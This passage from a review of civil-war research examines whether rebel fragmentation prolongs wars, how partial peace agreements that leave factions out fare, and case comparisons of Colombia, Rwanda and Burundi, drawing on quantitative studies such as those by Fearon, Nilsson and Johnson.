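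Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham's *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013) uses annual data she collected on the internal structure of self-determination movements. It found that more divided movements were much more likely to enter a civil war, and to be in one in any given year. In the first finding, the divisions came before the war, so a long war could not have caused them. The second is less clear because a decade-long war contributes ten years of data, and the divisions in the later years may be a result of the war.

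Her evidence shows that division can cause trouble before any fighting starts, which we would not expect from Driscoll's account of commanders for hire. But her study doesn't show that divided movements fight longer wars, since what makes war more likely to begin need not make it harder to end. A government may also have spent years dividing a movement by favouring some leaders and jailing others, and those actions could themselves provoke a war.

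### Land and contraband

Other scholars have explained the length of civil wars without counting factions. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, sorted 128 civil wars from 1945 to 1999 by length and looked for features shared by the longest wars and features shared by the shortest. A quarter of the wars lasted two years or less, and another quarter lasted at least 12. After adjusting for wars still going on, he estimated the median at 7.1 years.

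Wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions lasted a median of about 2 years, against 9 for the rest. Two kinds of war were very long. Fearon calls the first kind "sons of the soil" wars, in which an ethnic minority on the edge of a country fights state-backed migrants from the dominant group, or fights over profits from local fuel and minerals. The Chittagong Hills of Bangladesh and the southern Philippines are examples. The 21 wars he found of this kind had an estimated median length of 23.2 years, against 5.8 for other wars. In the second kind, rebels drew much of their income from contraband such as cocaine, opium or diamonds. These 17 wars had an estimated median length of 28.1 years, against 6.0 for the rest. When Fearon put his variables into one model, a sons-of-the-soil war lasted about 3.1 times as long as it otherwise would, and a contraband war about 2.6 times.

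He explains both patterns by the commitment problem, which can arise between only two parties. A government that is temporarily weak may offer a region autonomy, but the rebels expect it to take it back once it recovers. They have even more reason to expect this if voters or officials in the capital want land for settlers. Contraband makes the problem worse because fighters who earn money from it during the war have less to gain from a doubtful peace.

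Fearon's evidence also has weaknesses. He chose his variables after looking at which wars were long, so they were bound to fit those wars well, and he says he should have set aside a third or half of the cases to test the patterns. Ten of the 17 contraband wars had not ended, so the median length for all 17 depends heavily on the statistical curve he fitted. He also suspects that any rebel group that survives long enough may eventually take up drug trafficking, in which case long wars would lead to contraband as well as result from it.

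The two explanations are hard to weigh against each other because they apply to some of the same wars. Cunningham names Colombia, Afghanistan, Kashmir and Somalia as examples of very long multiparty wars. Colombia's war, which Fearon dates at 37 years by 2000, is also one of his leading contraband cases. Burma had both opium and several rebellious minorities on its borders. Contraband could even cause both the division into factions and the length of a war, since a commander who controls a diamond mine can pay his own men and has less need of his superiors. Fearon's analysis has no variable for the number of factions, and the 2009 dyadic study has none for contraband, so each may leave out a main cause of long wars.

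Researchers also count wars differently, which affects the answer. Fearon counts separate wars when rebel groups with distinct aims fight the same state on distinct fronts with little coordination. He also counts a new war when a main party drops out and the fighting goes on, as in Somalia after the fall of Siad Barre in 1991. These rules are reasonable, but they split some long wars with many factions into several shorter ones with fewer. A researcher who kept those wars whole would find a stronger link between the number of factions and duration.

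### Which came first

Long wars have more time to produce factions. In an invented example, every war has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year and a 10 per cent chance of gaining a new faction, and new factions have no effect on either chance. Wars that end without gaining a faction last about 5 years on average, those that gain one last about 10, and those that gain two last about 15. A researcher who compared the total length of each war with its total number of factions would wrongly conclude that each faction adds five years of war.

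Monthly data solve this problem. In the example, a war with four factions is exactly as likely to end in any given month as a war with two, so a month-by-month analysis would correctly find no effect. Cunningham's design avoids the simplest form of the problem, and so does the 2009 study, because it records when each group was active.

Neither design can rule out that something else causes both the factions and the delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all wars occur in strong states, where a war has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year and a 5 per cent chance of gaining a faction. The other half occur in weak states, where the figures are 4 per cent and 20 per cent. Factions have no effect on when a war ends. Among wars still going after five years, those that have gained a faction have about a 6 per cent chance of ending in the next year, compared with about 12 per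 cent for the rest. The wars are the same age and the factions came first, yet the factions seem to halve the chance of peace, a larger effect than the 32 per cent in the dyadic study.

There is evidence that real wars have such shared causes. Litvak-Zur (2022), in *What's in It for Me?*, a dissertation on relations between armed groups, reports Barbara Walter's 2019 finding that governments with more soldiers or larger police forces faced fewer rebel groups. Large populations that suffer discrimination, and a larger number of distinct ethnic or religious groups, were associated with more rebel groups. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, found that the length of civil wars depended on both conditions before the war and events during it. If some of the conditions that prolong wars also increase the number of rebel groups, the correlation between factions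 and duration will overstate the effect of the factions.

Controls help only if they capture the shared cause. The 2009 study controls for income per head, the usual measure of a state's strength. But Cunningham and his co-authors point out that Fearon and David Laitin read low income as a sign of a weak state, while Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler read it as a sign that rebels give up little by fighting. A national average also misses local weakness. They give the example of Colombia, which is not an especially weak state but could not drive the FARC guerrillas out of remote areas. If several groups can hide in the same mountains, the mountains may explain both the number of groups and the length of the war. The 2009 study also measures whether rebels hold territory, which captures some of this local weakness but not all of it.

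Another difficulty is that monthly data record when a faction appeared but not why. Hardliners may stay inside a movement while it is winning and break away only when a settlement they dislike starts to take shape. If that settlement was failing anyway, the data will still show a new faction followed by years of war, and the faction will seem to have prolonged the war. The bias can also run the other way, because peace talks themselves can split rebel groups. A new faction that appears shortly before a successful settlement would make fragmentation look harmless.

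The definition of a veto player can also bias the comparison. A group counts only if it can keep fighting alone, and the clearest evidence that it can is that it has done so. A group in a war that lasted fifteen years has had many chances to show this, while a similar group in a war that ended after eight months may have had none. Researchers who identify veto players after a war ends will therefore tend to find more of them in long wars. Measures such as troop numbers or weapons sources depend less on hindsight, though estimates for a small rebel army are often poor until someone has fought it for a while.

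### Measures other than a count

Estimates of how many civil wars have several rebel groups vary widely. Litvak-Zur cites research in which more than half of the civil conflicts since 1946, and 64 per cent of those since the 1980s, had more than one rebel group. In the 2009 dyadic data, only about a quarter did. Researchers probably differ in what they count as a rebel group, such as whether they include splinters, local militias, or groups that killed fewer than 25 people in a year.

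A count also treats every group as equal. Arı and Gizelis, in *Civil Conflict Fragmentation and the Effectiveness of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, replaced it with an index that economists use to measure competition between firms. They took each rebel group's share of the battle deaths in its conflict, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1. If four groups each account for a quarter of the deaths, the index is 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75. If one group accounts for 95 per cent and three others share the rest, it is about 0.10. The count is four in both cases, though only the first government faces four serious opponents.

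Arı and Gizelis applied the index to civil conflicts around the world from 1990 to 2013. Where the UN had no peacekeepers, fragmentation went with a 31 per cent lower chance of the conflict ending at any given time. Where peacekeepers were present, the estimate was an 11 per cent higher chance, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. A plain count of rebel groups gave similar results, so the older studies were probably not badly misled by using one. The figure of 31 per cent is also close to the 32 per cent from the dyadic study, although the two measure division differently and cover different periods. (A direct comparison would be unwise, because one is the effect of having any other group at all and the other depends on how evenly the fighting is spread.)

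They also re-examined monthly battle deaths in African civil conflicts from 1992 to 2011. When there were no UN troops, greater fragmentation in one month was followed by more deaths in the next, but this difference disappeared when there were enough troops. They do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The UN chooses where to send its missions, and only 27 countries with a civil conflict in their data received peacekeepers. The comparison understates what peacekeepers achieve if the UN mainly goes to the hardest wars, as several studies suggest, and overstates it if the UN goes where the parties have already decided to stop fighting.

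Their finding is compatible with Cunningham's figures, in which 10 of 16 UN peacebuilding missions succeeded in two-party wars but only 3 of 11 did in multiparty wars. Arı and Gizelis compare the UN to firefighters, who put out small fires more often but may make a bigger difference to a large one. Missions could likewise fail more often in multiparty wars and still do more good there. The gap in Cunningham's figures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if the number of parties made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 8 per cent of the time.

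The index has a drawback for testing a theory of vetoes, because it measures how much fighting each group does, not how much it could do. If two equally strong groups fight a government and one observes a ceasefire for a year while keeping its army, the index falls from 0.5 to 0, although that group could still wreck a settlement. The index would therefore omit a group when its veto matters most, while it waits to see what its rival gets, as Cunningham's theory says many groups will.

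Litvak-Zur measures the pattern of alliances and enmities. In network theory, relations are balanced when they are consistent, so that two allies share the same enemies. If one rebel group is allied with two others that are fighting each other, the network is unbalanced, and nobody can be sure which side the first group will choose. She argues that consistent behaviour makes promises easier to believe. In her Cox models, conflicts were more likely to end when balance increased alongside the rebels' military strength. On this view, four factions in two steady camps could be easier to reconcile than three whose alliances keep changing. This fits Cunningham's argument about shifting alliances better than his count of veto players.

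Longoni (2021), in *How civil conflicts end*, distinguishes the number of groups in an armed opposition from how fiercely they compete and how evenly power is spread among them. He combined statistics on conflicts from 1989 to 2017 with a close study of four episodes of war in Uganda between 1980 and 2017, and concludes that all three factors affect how wars end. Comparing wars within Uganda holds constant many things that differ between countries, such as terrain and colonial history, though Uganda's government and its neighbours changed a great deal over those years. Longoni also used cross-validation, fitting a model to part of the data and checking it on the rest, which Fearon regretted not doing.

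None of these measures captures how far apart the factions' aims are, which Jenne thinks matters more than their number.

### Separating cause from effect

The ideal experiment would split some rebel movements at random and leave others whole. Findley and Rudloff could do this in their simulation, where splits did not always lengthen the war. In real wars, researchers need an event that divides a movement for reasons unrelated to the prospects of peace. One candidate is the sudden death of a leader from illness or an accident. Researchers could compare movements that lost a leader this way with similar movements whose leader recovered from a serious illness or accident. If such deaths often led to splits, and the wars that followed were longer, the split would be a more plausible cause of the longer war than it is when hardliners choose when to leave.

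A leader's death could change a war in other ways. It might demoralise the fighters or bring in a successor who is readier to settle. The researchers would therefore have to compare deaths that split a movement with deaths after which one successor took over. They would also need to know how cohesive each movement was beforehand, since a cohesive one is more likely to survive the loss of its leader. People who had seen only the evidence available before the death, and did not know how the war ended, would have to rate that cohesion, as well as each group's aims and strength.

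The study should follow every rebel group separately, so that waiting for the last one to stop fighting does not count as difficulty in bargaining, and it should record how each group's war ended. If holding out prolongs these wars, splits should delay agreements in particular, and groups that sign late should get better terms relative to their strength than groups that sign early. If a divided army is the reason, government victories should become rarer even where nobody is negotiating. Few rebel leaders die of natural causes in the middle of a war, so the sample would be small, and the study would provide little evidence about wars that had several separate movements from the start.

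## What happens when a peace agreement leaves a faction out?

Researchers who study how long wars last mostly ask when the last group stops fighting. Governments often cannot wait for that, so they make peace with one rebel group while another fights on. An agreement that at least one rebel group has not signed is called a partial agreement, and its value depends largely on whether the groups that did sign keep to it.

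Many writers on peacemaking expect an agreement that leaves a faction out to fail. The excluded group, which Stedman calls an outside spoiler, would keep attacking, and the fighting would eventually draw the signatories back in. Roy Licklider advised mediators in 2001 to resist an easy deal with moderates, because such deals are very likely to fail. Jeffrey Rubin thought that a deal among all the parties able to disrupt it would be harder to reach but more likely to survive.

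*Partial Peace* (Nilsson 2008) predicts the opposite, that signatories will usually keep the peace with each other even if an excluded group fights on. Signatories know who is missing when they sign, and they can usually guess that the missing group will keep fighting, since its failure to reach a deal suggests that it and the government still disagree about how the war would end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rebel leader values war at 25, peace at 35 if everyone signs, and peace at 30 if a rival group stays outside and fights. He signs a partial agreement because 30 is more than 25. The rival's later attacks give him no reason to change his mind, because he already expected them to lower the value of peace by 5. He would reconsider only if they lowered it by more than 10, twice what he expected.

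This is closer to Kydd and Walter's model than it seems, because people learn little from an attack they expected, and such an attack should do little harm in either theory.

Nilsson predicted that if excluded groups fight on, a partial agreement would leave peace among the signatories intact but make fighting somewhere in the country more likely.

### Peace among signatories and peace in the country

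To test this, Nilsson measured the two kinds of peace separately. She used every agreement in the Uppsala data that a government and at least one rebel group had signed to settle all or part of their dispute, a total of 82 agreements in 40 conflicts between 1989 and 2004. Nine of the agreements were in Chad. Signatory peace lasts until the government and a group that signed fight each other again, at the usual threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year. Overall peace lasts until the government fights any group that was active before the agreement, including those that didn't sign.

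The measures can give very different results, as they did in Colombia. The government signed with a guerrilla group called the EPL in 1991, but the larger FARC and ELN stayed out and kept fighting, so overall peace failed at once. Signatory peace lasted 13 years, until fighting with the EPL again reached 25 deaths in 2004.

Nilsson used the same kind of Cox model as the studies of duration. She controlled for how long and how deadly the war had been, whether the parties were fighting over territory or the government, whether peacekeepers were present and, in most models, whether the agreement shared power. She also ran the analysis on 84 pairs of a government and a rebel group. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent margins of error, calculated from the test statistics she published.

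| Comparison | Hazard ratio for renewed fighting | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting among signatories: agreement that leaves a group out, against one that includes all | 0.75 | 0.4–1.4 |
| Fighting by anyone: the same comparison | 1.84 | 1.1–3.1 |
| A group that has not signed, against one that has | 2.00 | 1.3–3.1 |
| A signatory whose agreement leaves a group out, against other signatories | 1.14 | 0.5–2.6 |
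| A signatory while an excluded group is fighting, against other signatories | 1.05 | 0.4–2.7 |

All five results match Nilsson's predictions. Leaving a group out raised the risk of some renewed fighting by 84 per cent. It had no significant effect on the signatories, though the estimate for them was in the direction of a more durable peace. She suggests that outside powers may push reluctant groups into all-inclusive agreements, which those groups then break. Groups that had not signed were twice as likely to fight as groups that had. In a rougher calculation, she estimated that a signatory could expect about eight years of peace and a non-signatory about two. For partial agreements alone, the figures were six years and one and a half.

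### How firm these results are

The finding that exclusion does not affect signatories rests on few events. Signatories returned to war 29 times in the analysis of agreements and 33 times in the analysis of pairs. The margin of error in the last row of the table runs from 0.4 to 2.7, so fighting by outsiders might more than halve the signatories' risk of returning to war or more than double it. Nilsson looked for a large effect and did not find one, which is a weaker result than her conclusion that fighting by outsiders does not affect the signatories' commitment.

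The 84 per cent result also depends on how she controls for the number of parties. Her main model separates two-party wars from the rest, because an agreement in a two-party war includes everyone by definition. When she used a simple count of parties instead, exclusion was still associated with more fighting, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. This may be because wars with excluded groups tend to have more groups, which makes it more likely that at least one of them fights.

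The doubled risk for non-signatories is also no longer statistically significant once the model includes power-sharing. Nilsson left power-sharing out because excluded groups hardly ever receive anything in an agreement. In her view, power-sharing may be why signatories stay at peace, in which case controlling for it removes part of the effect she wants to measure. That is a fair defence, but it also means we cannot tell from her data whether a signature without posts or territory would keep a group at peace.

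Finally, her main analysis follows only groups that were already fighting before the agreement. She found much the same results when she repeated the analysis of overall peace with new groups included, but that check does not address a signatory's fighters who went back to war under another name.

### Signatories who return under another name

Nilsson cites the Philippines as an example of a partial peace that held. The government signed an agreement in 1996 with the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF), a Muslim separatist movement in the south, and she counts the peace as lasting although two other groups, the MILF and Abu Sayyaf, fought on. She notes in a footnote that a faction of the MNLF also took up arms, but says the MNLF itself can be seen as having kept its commitment.

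Duursma and Fliervoet describe the same agreement less favourably. The MNLF, which signed it, remained at peace, but many members believed that their leaders had kept its benefits for themselves. Large numbers, including fighters, defected to the MILF and Abu Sayyaf, which the agreement had left out, and two new splinter groups formed.

Chelsea Johnson (2023), in *Causal Pathways of Rebel Defection from Negotiated Settlements*, argues that signatories often split or merge with other groups, and that data built on pairs of governments and named rebel groups conceal these cases. In her account, an agreement produces losers inside the group that signs. A disgruntled commander who wants to go back to war needs money, weapons and recruits. An excluded group that is still fighting can supply them, so he may join it even if the two were recently enemies.

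Her main case is Uganda. The Uganda People's Democratic Army, formed mostly by northern soldiers from the government Yoweri Museveni had overthrown, split over the terms of an agreement in 1988. About 2,200 of its troops disarmed, at most a fifth of the total. In 1990 its exiled political leader made his own deal, which the remaining officers saw as a betrayal. They and at least 5,000 troops joined Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army, which had been weak and badly trained. Quantitative researchers have generally classed this peace process as a success, because the name of the Uganda People's Democratic Army disappears from the data after 1987.

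Johnson then followed 159 rebel signatories of agreements in sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 2015, each for five years. Only 46 fully demobilised. In 47 cases the leadership took the group back to war, and in 54 the group split and part of it fought on. In 36 of those splits, the breakaway part formally merged with a group outside the agreement. The number of signatories divided over the terms while an excluded group was active was also 54, and only two of them fully demobilised.

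These figures cast serious doubt on the claim that excluded groups leave signatories unaffected, but they do not refute it. A faction that merged with an excluded group might have gone back to war without one, as 13 of the splinter factions did, typically with a foreign sponsor or valuable resources. To know how much difference the excluded groups made, we would need to compare divided signatories that had an excluded group to ally with and similar ones that had none. Johnson's theory is compatible with part of Nilsson's, since a leader may have expected his rivals' attacks when he signed without foreseeing that his own lieutenants might join them.

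### Wars that split and then return

Groups also split during wars, long before any peace agreement. In *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence*, Rudloff and Findley (2016) studied whether such splits affect the peace that follows. They used propensity score matching on two datasets of civil wars since the Second World War to compare wars in which a group had split with otherwise similar wars in which none had. Peace was shorter after the wars with splits.

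This is compatible with the same researchers' simulation, in which wars with fragmenting combatants often ended in a settlement. A government may find it easy to settle with a divided enemy and then have to fight one of the enemy's factions again five years later. Rudloff and Findley warn that a government that splits its opponents to end a war may get a shorter peace. Driscoll's president would be taking that risk. Tajikistan's civil war did not resume, but one country is weak evidence against an average.

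Matching can correct only for differences that researchers have measured. If they haven't measured a state's weakness, that weakness could still cause both the split and the next war, just as it could cause both extra factions and a long war.

### Keeping the promises

In Nilsson's account, a leader makes his decision when he signs, already expecting the excluded group to fight. In practice, he also learns afterwards whether the government keeps its word, and so do the factions that stayed out.

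In *Implementing the Peace*, Joshi and Quinn (2015) measured how much of each comprehensive peace agreement signed since 1989 the parties carried out. The more they carried out, the longer peace lasted, both between the signatories and between the government and groups that had not signed. In a companion article, *Watch and learn* (2016), they found that governments that kept their commitments to signatories later faced fewer armed challenges from other groups. They think these other groups watch how the government treats those that made peace and revise their opinion of the government.

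The earlier example of a prize of 100 shows how this could work. The smallest rebel group expects 15 from war, and the government offers it 20, but suppose the offer is worth only 5 if the government is dishonest. The group should sign only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the government is honest. It starts at 50 per cent, so it refuses and watches what happens to the larger group, which has signed. An honest government carries out the larger group's agreement nine times in ten, and a dishonest one does so three times in ten, for show. If the government carries it out, the smallest group becomes 75 per cent sure that the government is honest and signs. If the government breaks it, the figure falls to about 12 per cent and the group keeps fighting.

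On this view, a partial agreement can be a first step towards a complete one. It can also discredit the government if it breaks its promises, which gives the signatories a grievance and confirms the suspicions of the factions left out. Quinn and Sharif, in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, often trace renewed fighting between signatories to failures to implement the agreement. These failures concern short-term goals in wars over the government and long-term policies on autonomy in wars over territory. They also report that most countries where peace breaks down return to it within a year, and that spoilers seldom derail a peace process in the long run. These findings are more encouraging than the count of short-lived accords that Pearlman cites, partly because that count includes accords that failed and then recovered.

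The link between implementation and outsiders staying quiet has other possible explanations. A government can carry out an agreement more easily when nobody else is attacking it, so calm may help cause implementation as well as result from it. Peace with one group also frees soldiers to fight another. DeRouen and Olson Lounsbery note that governments may sign with one group in the hope of negotiating with the next, but also to target their military effort more precisely. In that case, the outsiders may give up because they are losing, whether or not they trust the government.

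What the parties promise may matter as well as whether they keep their promises. Earlier research emphasised the process of negotiation, while *A substantive approach to peace* (2025) examines the issues that rebel groups raise and how these bear on whether an agreement lasts. A government could hand over every promised ministry on time and still face war if the rebels had mainly wanted autonomy. The share of promises kept would not reflect this, because it counts only the promises that were made.

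### How peace talks create factions

The excluded groups discussed so far already existed when the talks began, but many others form because of the talks. Duursma and Fliervoet explain why a peace process may divide a rebel group at three stages.

When talks open, a faction's members have to decide whether to negotiate and who will speak for them. Hardliners may leave because the leaders are willing to compromise. An ambitious deputy who was not invited may leave in the hope that forming his own group will earn him a seat. Splitting is also safer during talks because fighting usually subsides, so the army and former comrades are less likely to attack a new splinter group.

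When a rebel leader signs a peace agreement, others in the movement learn who has gained and who has lost, and the losers may split off. Hours after one leader of the main Darfur rebel movement signed the 2006 agreement, several of the movement's factions broke away. In the Congo, Wamba dia Wamba, who led a faction of the RCD, got a place for himself in a transitional government but nothing for his top commander, Mbuse Nyamwisi. Nyamwisi formed his own faction, RCD-ML, and used it to win a seat too.

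Members who accepted the agreement may find during implementation that the government is not honouring it, or that their own leaders are keeping the rewards, as many in the MNLF believed.

Duursma and Fliervoet tested these ideas on government–rebel pairs from 1975 to 2011, recording whether a rebel group split in each year. A group had about a 0.5 per cent chance of splitting in a year of active fighting without talks, and a 3.3 per cent chance in a year with talks. When they separated the stages of the peace process, the chance rose most, to 11.6 per cent, while talks were going on without producing an agreement. It was 2.9 per cent in years when the parties signed one. The opening of talks had a significant effect only when they added years without active fighting, and implementation had no significant effect in either version.

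If rebel groups had an 11.6 per cent chance of splitting in each year of talks, about 31 per cent would split over three years of talks, compared with 2 per cent over three years without talks. Efforts to make peace would then partly determine the number of factions.

The figure of 11.6 per cent for ongoing talks may be high partly because of how Duursma and Fliervoet define the category. It contains only years in which the parties did not reach an agreement, and a split may be the reason they did not. If so, some of the 11.6 per cent reflects splits preventing agreement rather than talks causing splits. The estimates also rest on few events, since only 29 splits took place in years when the parent group was actively fighting. To make the comparison fairer, Duursma and Fliervoet matched years with talks to similar years without them. The effect remained, though they acknowledge that matching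 reduced but did not remove the differences between the two sets of years.

Their data do correct a mistake in earlier work, which dated a split to the year the new group first appeared in the Uppsala data. A group appears there once it has fought the government at the required level. Fewer than a third of splinter groups appear in the year they broke away, and the average delay is 3.4 years. The SLM/A-Unity faction in Darfur left its parent group in 2006, during the peace process, but entered the data in 2007, when no peace process was under way. A researcher using the later date would not have connected the split with the talks.

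Talks are one cause of splits, and state violence can be another. *One for All*, which covers armed groups from 1946 to 2008, reports that a rebel group was also more likely to fragment when the state carried out campaigns of mass violence against the civilians the group claimed to represent. If a government starts negotiating after such a campaign, its opponents may already be splitting, and observers could wrongly blame the talks.

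### Colombia after 2016

Duursma and Fliervoet's data end in 2011, before one of the clearest examples of a group fragmenting after an agreement. The FARC signed a peace agreement with the Colombian government in 2016, and about 13,000 of its members demobilised. According to *Peace versus Profit*, dozens of splinter groups emerged within a few years and took over roughly half of the FARC's former territory. Most of the founders were low- or mid-ranking commanders, and no top leader joined them until several years later. The article argues that opportunities for profit drew the founders. A signatory's leaders can therefore correctly anticipate attacks by rival groups and still misjudge how their own commanders will respond when coca-growing land becomes available.

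The largest dissident coalition, the EMC, soon had a competitor, Segunda Marquetalia, whose leaders had disarmed and then accused the government of betraying the agreement. Garrison reports in *FARC Against FARC*, a newsletter essay, that President Gustavo Petro's attempt to negotiate with both coalitions split each one again because their units disagreed about whether to keep talking.

The fighters who kept the agreement have suffered from these divisions. Almost 400 of them, about 3 per cent of those who demobilised, had been murdered by the time The Conversation published *Former Farc fighters who signed 2016 peace deal now live amid threats*. Colombia Peace's *FARC Dissident Groups* reports that dissidents often kill their former comrades. Colombia Reports describes an EMC unit ordering demobilised fighters to leave Miravalle, a hamlet founded for their return to civilian life, claiming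 that they were hiding members of Segunda Marquetalia.

*Either with us or against us* (2026) documents this threat as a wider problem for programmes that disarm former rebels, and links the selective killing of demobilised fighters to the fragmentation of rebel groups. Walter was mainly concerned that a disarmed group could not defend itself against the government. In Colombia, former fighters also have to fear people who know their names, their families and where they used to hide. Even a state that is sincere about the agreement may be unable to protect them. Some may decide that it is safer to rejoin an armed group, even if their organisation signed the agreement.

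### Which wars get an agreement

These researchers mostly agree that groups outside an agreement tend to go on fighting, so a partial agreement seldom brings peace to a whole country. They disagree about how the signatories behave, partly because they count different things.

Suppose a government signs with group A while group B fights on. Two years later, a third of A's fighters leave, take a new name and ally themselves with B. By Nilsson's measure of signatory peace, the agreement has held, but by her measure of overall peace, it failed in the first year. Johnson would count A as a signatory that splintered. Joshi and Quinn might count the breakaway fighters as a challenge from an outside group, although they had belonged to the group that signed. Rudloff and Findley, who measure peace after wars end, might not regard this war as over. None of these choices is wrong, but a reader who compared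 only the headline results would think the researchers disagreed about the facts.

The wars in these studies are also not a random sample. *Rebel commitment to peace processes* (2026) reports that some rebel groups withdraw during informal talks, some during formal negotiations and some only after signing. A study of agreements includes only groups that reached the last stage. Those groups may have been ready to stop anyway, and some of Nilsson's signatories had stopped fighting before they signed. The gap between eight years of peace for signatories and two for the rest therefore probably overstates the effect of signing. Her coding widens the gap a little more, because it counts a group that signs, returns to war and then stays out of the next agreement as a non-signatory.

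Selection matters even more for the main finding. In an invented example, the group that would be excluded is weak in 50 wars and strong in another 50. A partial agreement would break down among its signatories 30 per cent of the time if that group was weak and 70 per cent of the time if it was strong. The parties expect this, so they sign partial agreements in 45 of the wars with weak outsiders and in only 5 of those with strong ones. About 17 of the 50 agreements then fail, or 34 per cent. If all-inclusive agreements fail 30 per cent of the time, a researcher would find almost no difference and might conclude that excluding a group is harmless, although excluding a strong one more than doubles the risk.

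The parties in this example behave as Nilsson's theory predicts. They foresee which agreements outsiders would wreck and avoid them, which makes the difference disappear. Nilsson notes that some agreements never come about because the parties think the prospects are too bleak, and she recommends studying wars without agreements too. But she also concludes that outside powers may do well to promote agreements even when some groups cannot be brought in. That advice is sound when the signatories are willing and only need help with the details. A mediator who used aid or threats to push a reluctant group into a partial agreement would override the judgement that made the agreements in her data safe. If the group left outside was strong, the mediator could expect a failure rate closer to 70 per cent than to 34.

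## Peace processes with many factions: Rwanda, Burundi, Myanmar and Syria

Mediators must decide whom to invite before anyone can know which groups will hold together or how strong they will be when an agreement takes effect. Cunningham's comparison of Rwanda and Burundi shows how much can depend on that decision. The two neighbours both have a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority and fought civil wars in the 1990s, but Rwanda's war had two combatants and Burundi's had several.

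### A quick agreement in Rwanda

The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army formed mainly by Tutsi refugees in Uganda, invaded Rwanda in October 1990. Formal talks with the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana began in Arusha, Tanzania, in 1992, and the two sides signed a full settlement in August 1993. Cunningham argues that they settled quickly because there were only two sides, which started talking early and could learn from the fighting what to concede. The RPF advanced close to the capital, Kigali, in February 1993, and the final agreement gave it 40 per cent of the soldiers and half of the officers in a merged army.

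The agreement gave no place to the Coalition for the Defence of the Republic (CDR), a Hutu extremist party. The CDR opposed sharing power with the RPF, and the RPF refused to sit with it in the transitional institutions. In February 1994 opponents killed Martin Bucyana, a CDR leader. A chronology by Stettenheim records the settlement's rapid collapse. On 6 April attackers shot down a plane carrying Habyarimana and the president of Burundi as it approached Kigali. The next day soldiers killed the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, and ten Belgian peacekeepers assigned to protect her. Belgium withdrew its troops, the RPF resumed fighting on 8 April, and on 21 April the UN Security Council cut the peacekeeping force from 2,500 to 270. At least 100,000 people had died by the end of April, and almost a million by the time the RPF declared the war over on 18 July.

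The speed of the 1993 agreement supports Cunningham's theory, but the genocide does not fit it well. Cunningham's *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars* (2011) reports that wars with more veto players kill more people, are more likely to involve genocide and lead to shorter periods of peace. Rwanda's war had only two combatants, yet it involved genocide and the peace lasted only eight months. One exception does not refute a statistical tendency, but Cunningham chose Rwanda to show how much easier bargaining is with two sides.

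The CDR had a youth militia but no army in the war, and it could not have kept the war going alone, so it was not a veto player by Cunningham's three criteria. Its allies in the president's party, the army and the presidential guard had far more armed men, and they organised the killing together. The government therefore arguably failed the test of cohesion, because the people who signed the settlement for it could not persuade their own officers to accept it. This left Rwanda with three camps, only two of which had agreed to the settlement.

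This interpretation saves the theory only if an observer could have made it before April 1994. To some extent one could have, since in January the commander of the UN force, Roméo Dallaire, warned UN headquarters that militias were hiding weapons and preparing to kill Tutsi. Cunningham also addresses the problem, devoting part of his chapter to veto players who were not combatants. But a dataset of several hundred wars has to rely on what researchers can observe, and armies are easier to observe than plots inside them.

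It is less clear what the mediators should have done. Giving the CDR seats might have committed it to the settlement, or might have given it a legal way to block a settlement it had already rejected. Stedman treats the hardliners as a total spoiler. If he is right, coercion was the only one of his three responses with much hope of working, and the Security Council withdrew most of the troops who might have used it. The talks may also have gone quickly partly because the people most opposed to the outcome had no say in it.

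### A slow one in Burundi

In October 1993 Tutsi officers killed Burundi's first elected Hutu president. Some leaders of his party went underground and founded the National Council for the Defence of Democracy (CNDD), with an armed wing called the Forces for the Defence of Democracy (FDD). An older Hutu movement, Palipehutu, was already fighting.

Early mediators in Burundi had some of the same worries as those in Rwanda. *Preventing Genocide*, a report from the United States Institute of Peace, argued for more outside pressure to bring extremists into power-sharing talks that could protect their essential interests. It described leaks in neighbouring countries' economic sanctions and tension between the government and the facilitator, the former Tanzanian president Julius Nyerere. In mid-1996 the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic group that had helped mediate in Mozambique, arranged secret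 talks between the government and the CNDD.

All-party talks on Burundi opened at Arusha in 1998, but by then the two rebel movements, the CNDD and Palipehutu, had both split. The mediators kept dealing with the CNDD's founder and Palipehutu's political leaders, although most of the CNDD's fighters now followed a breakaway organisation, the CNDD-FDD, and Palipehutu's fighters followed the Palipehutu-FNL. Nineteen parties signed an agreement in August 2000. Most had no army, and the two organisations doing most of the fighting were absent.

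The war continued. In 2003 the CNDD-FDD signed its own agreement, which gave it four ministries and 40 per cent of officer posts in a new army. It won the elections of 2005, and its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, became president. The FNL agreed to a ceasefire in 2006, fought again in 2008 and then gave up its arms to become a political party.

The CNDD-FDD did far better than the rebel politicians who signed in 2000, as the theory of holding out predicts. But it was also by far the strongest rebel army, so it would have won good terms whenever it signed. The FNL is a better test because it signed last and got much less. By 2006 the government already included the other rebels and needed the FNL's signature less, so signing last gave it no advantage.

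The 2000 agreement excluded the main rebels, but most of its signatories kept it, which fits Nilsson's results. Its rules on sharing posts between Hutu and Tutsi became the framework that the CNDD-FDD later joined. In 2015 Nkurunziza, whose party had not signed the agreement, ran for a third term even though his opponents said the agreement forbade it.

Rwanda's peace process was better than Burundi's if judged only by the length of the war, but it ended in far greater killing. Burundi's war killed about 300,000 people over some fifteen years, while the genocide in Rwanda killed about three times as many in a hundred days. This doesn't show that Burundi's slow talks prevented similar killing, because the two countries differed in many other ways. Tutsi officers controlled Burundi's army, for example. Still, a mediator who hurries to get two parties to sign should worry about who else could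 undo the agreement.

### Whom to invite

There are four kinds of advice, and they conflict mainly over groups that are dangerous and unwilling to sign, or groups that another party refuses to admit.

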